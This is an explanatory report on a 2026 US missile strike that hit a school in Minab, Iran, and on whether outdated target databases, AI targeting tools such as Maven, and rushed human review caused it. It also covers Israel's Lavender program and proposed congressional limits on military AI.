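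A stray missile is an unlikely explanation for the strike on the school, because the missiles apparently hit where they were aimed. Satellite images described by TribLive show precise hits on the school and at least six Revolutionary Guard buildings. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, called the hits "picture perfect."

The death toll is uncertain. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to KEYT, while KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* describes the 14 as teachers. Another common figure, 175, comes from Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Just Security reports at least 165 dead, including parents. An early report in L'Orient Today counted at least 150 dead, and a later estimate puts the number of children at 120. The highest totals come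 from a government at war with the United States, but even the lowest would make this one of the worst American mistakes in decades.

### A thousand targets in a day

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war, and 13,000 within a month. Other sources describe the first number differently. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that the United States "selected" more than 1,000 targets, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude model, which was embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000. If all three accounts were exact, commanders would have attacked nearly everything the software proposed. More likely, writers have used one number for different things.

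*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. In a sworn declaration in June, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven's work during the war. The officer linked this to the use of 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

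A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't measure the time spent on each target, because staff shared the work and had prepared many of the targets before the war. It is also uncertain whether AI made the pace possible. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, counted 17,000 targets of American and Israeli forces in 40 days and called the pace "near unprecedented in modern conflict." The 2003 air campaign in Iraq may have matched that pace, 425 targets a day, without Maven.

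The pace also did not guarantee success. Steven Feldstein, a former U.S. official, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to produce as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

### Why the school was on the target list

The first explanation was old data. On March 11, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's main intelligence office, still labeled the building as part of the naval base, and officers at U.S. Central Command used that label when they created coordinates for the strike.

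The label had once been correct. But between 2013 and 2016, Iranians put up a fence between the school and the base, removed watchtowers, opened three public entrances, and painted a sports field on the asphalt. They decorated the walls in blue and pink. The school also had a website or other online presence for years.

At least one American analyst flagged the changes in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times account of the inquiry, which The Decoder summarizes. The tool wasn't linked to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the note never reached commanders. Other people reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

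The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, three years after the fence went up, so its age alone cannot explain the mistake. Someone must have either missed the changes in the imagery or trusted the label over it.

The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. The school's entry is therefore unlikely to have been the only outdated one.

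These explanations fit together fairly well. The entry became outdated, an analyst recorded the change in the wrong place, and the people who used the entry in 2026 did not check it. It is less clear how much their superiors knew. According to Just Security's survey of the bills in Congress, the latest reporting by July indicated that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which relays CNN's reporting, adds that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began.

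If that is right, speed did contribute to the error, but at a much earlier stage than approval. The analysts ran out of time because of the date chosen for the attack and the number of targets chosen for the list. The officers who planned the opening strikes could have dropped the entries that nobody had refreshed, or postponed attacks on them, without requiring anyone to think faster.

Military doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command requested it here. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting profession had withered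 during two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people for the work.

### The suspicion that AI chose the school

Many people suspected AI at first, partly because the Pentagon and Anthropic had just quarreled in public over military uses of Claude. But *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published in Semafor on March 18, reported that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed human analysts. They said the naval base was a deliberate target and had probably come from a list the United States had built up over decades. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets.

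Albergotti's sources thought AI would probably have avoided this mistake. A closer look at satellite images or an ordinary internet search could have revealed the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Human reviewers would normally have checked the targets 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed something odd, they could have asked for a software comparison of old and new images.

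Much of this describes normal practice rather than what the staff did with this target. The report also came out before the story of the 2019 note, which changes the account slightly because one analyst had seen what others missed. Software avoids the mistake only if someone gives it the right information. A program that read only the official database would have repeated the old label. Just Security warns that Maven could thus have given a human error "a false aura of analytical confidence."

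Software also might not reliably spot such changes. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are old, and recognizing a tank is a different task from noticing a new fence, so they are only weak evidence against what Albergotti's sources say.

People, not AI, most likely put the school on the list. Software may still have moved the base up the list or matched it with a weapon, since Maven did both during the campaign. Investigators have reportedly examined whether AI tools passed on the old classification or failed to flag it, though officials think AI is unlikely to have been the cause.

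Lawfare argues that the Pentagon is at fault whether or not it used AI. That is right about responsibility, but the cause still matters for preventing future mistakes, because retraining a model would not repair a disconnected database. In 1999, long before Maven, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because they relied on an outdated map.

### An inquiry without a published report

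President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that U.S. forces "never target civilians." The military opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The investigators gave Central Command their findings in April. An official quoted by KEYT said the later delay occurred because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps that needed further examination.

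That explanation is plausible, given the age of the database problem, but one of CNN's sources said officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened. An Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. More than 120 days later, the administration had not directly accepted blame.

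Lawmakers demanded the findings on July 13 (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), a small outlet's account of a Bloomberg report, said that the investigation had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the findings would stay unpublished until after the November 3 elections at the earliest. No official report has surfaced as of early December, so the accounts of the missed note and the bypassed warnings are still based on well-sourced journalism rather than official findings.

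### From a listed target to a call for fire

The school was a fixed building on a prepared target list. No platoon was calling for help, and no enemy gun was about to move. The case therefore can't show whether five minutes is enough time to approve an artillery mission, and people who cite it as proof that fast fire support kills civilians are overstating what it shows. It is better evidence about how many targets a staff can verify and how good their data is.

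Verification could have been possible despite the number of targets. If ten analysts had been on duty around the clock for the 48 hours before the war and had checked only the first day's 1,000 targets, they would have had 29 minutes for each, enough to compare a recent satellite image with an old one and look up the address on a public map. The team size is hypothetical, and a real staff also has to verify many targets that it never attacks. But Albergotti reports that thousands of people work on these lists, so probably too few of them were assigned to this check.

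An officer handling a call for fire may depend on the same data, and a quick search of the no-strike list cannot find a school that nobody has added to it. Legal advice might not help either. Just Security points out that a legal review of the Minab target would have missed the error if it had relied on the same outdated label.

In an ordinary artillery mission, an observer can see the target, a protection the children in Minab lacked. A forward observer or drone operator who saw a playground would presumably report it. Counterfire aimed at a radar point has no observer unless the staff sends a drone, so it is the kind of fire support most exposed to an error like the one in Minab.

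The time between the missiles may also matter. After the first hit, the school told parents that children had survived and were sheltering inside. It is unknown whether anyone in the American chain of command reassessed the target before the second and third missiles hit. If the military had programmed all three in advance, nobody may have had a chance to reassess it. In an adjusted artillery mission, the observer watches every shell land and can stop the next one. Measuring only the time to the first shot gives an army no reason to preserve the pause between shots.

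The absence of a deadline counts against the attackers legally, because they must do what is feasible to verify a target, and a good deal is feasible when the target has stood in the same place for years. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that using outdated intelligence showed that the attackers failed to take all feasible precautions. Just Security largely agrees, but doubts that the strike was a war crime under international criminal law, because nobody appears to have known that the building was a school. It considers a more realistic charge to be dereliction of duty, an offense under American military law that can include negligence. Prosecutors would have to tie the failure to a particular person, which is hard when several offices each assumed that another had checked.

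### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Testimony about Gaza is more direct evidence about short reviews. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that marked people as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day. Reviewers mainly checked that the target was a man, although the officers understood the program to be wrong in about 10% of cases.

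At that error rate, an officer who reviewed 50 names a day would see about five wrong ones. Checking that each was a man would catch very few of them. The military also often attacked these targets at home; they were not gun crews about to leave a firing position. The 20-second reviews were probably due more to the length of the list than to any danger that the targets would escape.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. The military's account of its rules and the officers' account of 20-second checks could both be accurate, since officers could finish a required examination that quickly. The military did not publish review times and the officers were anonymous, so outsiders cannot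 tell how common such short checks were.

An expert interviewed by Responsible Statecraft fears that Israeli officers may be rubber-stamping the machine's output, and wants governments and the public to press Israel on how its human review works in practice. In the experiments with Israeli soldiers, participants were reluctant to approve strikes recommended by AI, which seems to contradict this fear. But they judged only a few scenarios, with no queue, while the officers in the +972 interviews went through dozens of names a day.

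*Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), a November report from the Norwegian Refugee Council, an aid organization, reviews civilian harm in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Gaza, Iran, Lebanon, Sudan and Ukraine. It concludes that AI produces targets faster than people can validate them, which displaces safeguards the law depends on. Human Rights Watch (2026) similarly warns that the speed and scale of AI-assisted attacks can make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible.

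Both claims depend on how many people check targets and on what commanders do with the targets left unchecked. If software proposes 500 targets and staff can verify only 100, the extra proposals do no harm as long as the commander attacks only those 100, but they become dangerous if the commander treats the other 400 as ready to attack. McAvoy and colleagues also describe much harm that has little to do with AI, including sieges, heavy explosives in cities and deliberate attacks on civilians. Drones, which can kill civilians with or without AI, are now the largest cause of civilian deaths in several of the conflicts.

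### The response in Washington

Witnesses told Congress on September 16 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, Oliverio reported. The strike on the school in Minab supports their view. People approved that target, apparently in good faith, but their approval protected no one because the information they had was wrong.

Senators had already introduced six bills on military AI in May and June. Elissa Slotkin's would ban a few uses, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Adam Schiff's would name an accountable commander for each engagement and require tests in settings with a realistic civilian presence. The Army has not reported such settings in its exercises at Fort Irwin and in Colorado. Kirsten Gillibrand's would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for further review. Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton want the Pentagon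 to study how AI affects users' skills and performance. Kelly has a separate bill on human responsibility, and Chris Coons and Jack Reed have one on testing and certification.

Parts of these bills are in the Senate's version of the annual defense bill. The Senate version would require commanders and operators to be able to supervise or stop a system's use of force, and to understand the situation in which they use it. They would also train to question and override the system's outputs, and the Pentagon would keep a record of failures.

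The House version would widen the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to cover software that recommends targets, weapons or plans. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He said the many specialists on a planning staff check one another, but it is almost impossible to see how an AI reached its answer. Retired general Bill Bender supports oversight but worries that Congress will be slow to loosen the rules as the technology improves.

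None of this is law yet, as far as public reports show. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version and a Senate committee had approved the Senate's, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers then have to agree on one text, which usually comes to a vote in December or January.

Just Security notes that the proposals do not address the consequences of faster and larger campaigns, or define how much time and information a person needs for a meaningful review. A minimum review time would be a crude rule because targets differ so much. Congress could instead require the military to report how many targets each reviewer handles, and bar attacks on fixed targets that nobody has checked against recent imagery, except in emergencies. The imagery rule would have applied to the school, but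 most of the current proposals would not have corrected the school's entry because they concern weapons and AI outputs.

The Pentagon says publicly that AI helps its forces act faster while people still make the decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" against Iran. Asked about the flaws in the target databases, a Defense Intelligence Agency spokesperson said its analysts' work was thorough. After the Los Angeles Times report, the Pentagon announced a program for AI agents. Some targeting experts also want more automation, such as a program that compares every target with public maps and sends mismatches to a person.

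Such a program could have found the school, and it is among the best uses of AI proposed in this debate. It would also produce false alarms, which someone would need time to check before a strike. The Pentagon has sharply cut resources for its work on civilian harm since early 2025, so it may have fewer people to check them.

*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) urges lawmakers to ask defense officials how they use AI for targeting and what protects civilians. For Minab, the most useful facts would be when someone last opened the school's file, what was in it, and how long that person looked at it. Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions, which could help investigators answer such questions after a future mistake.
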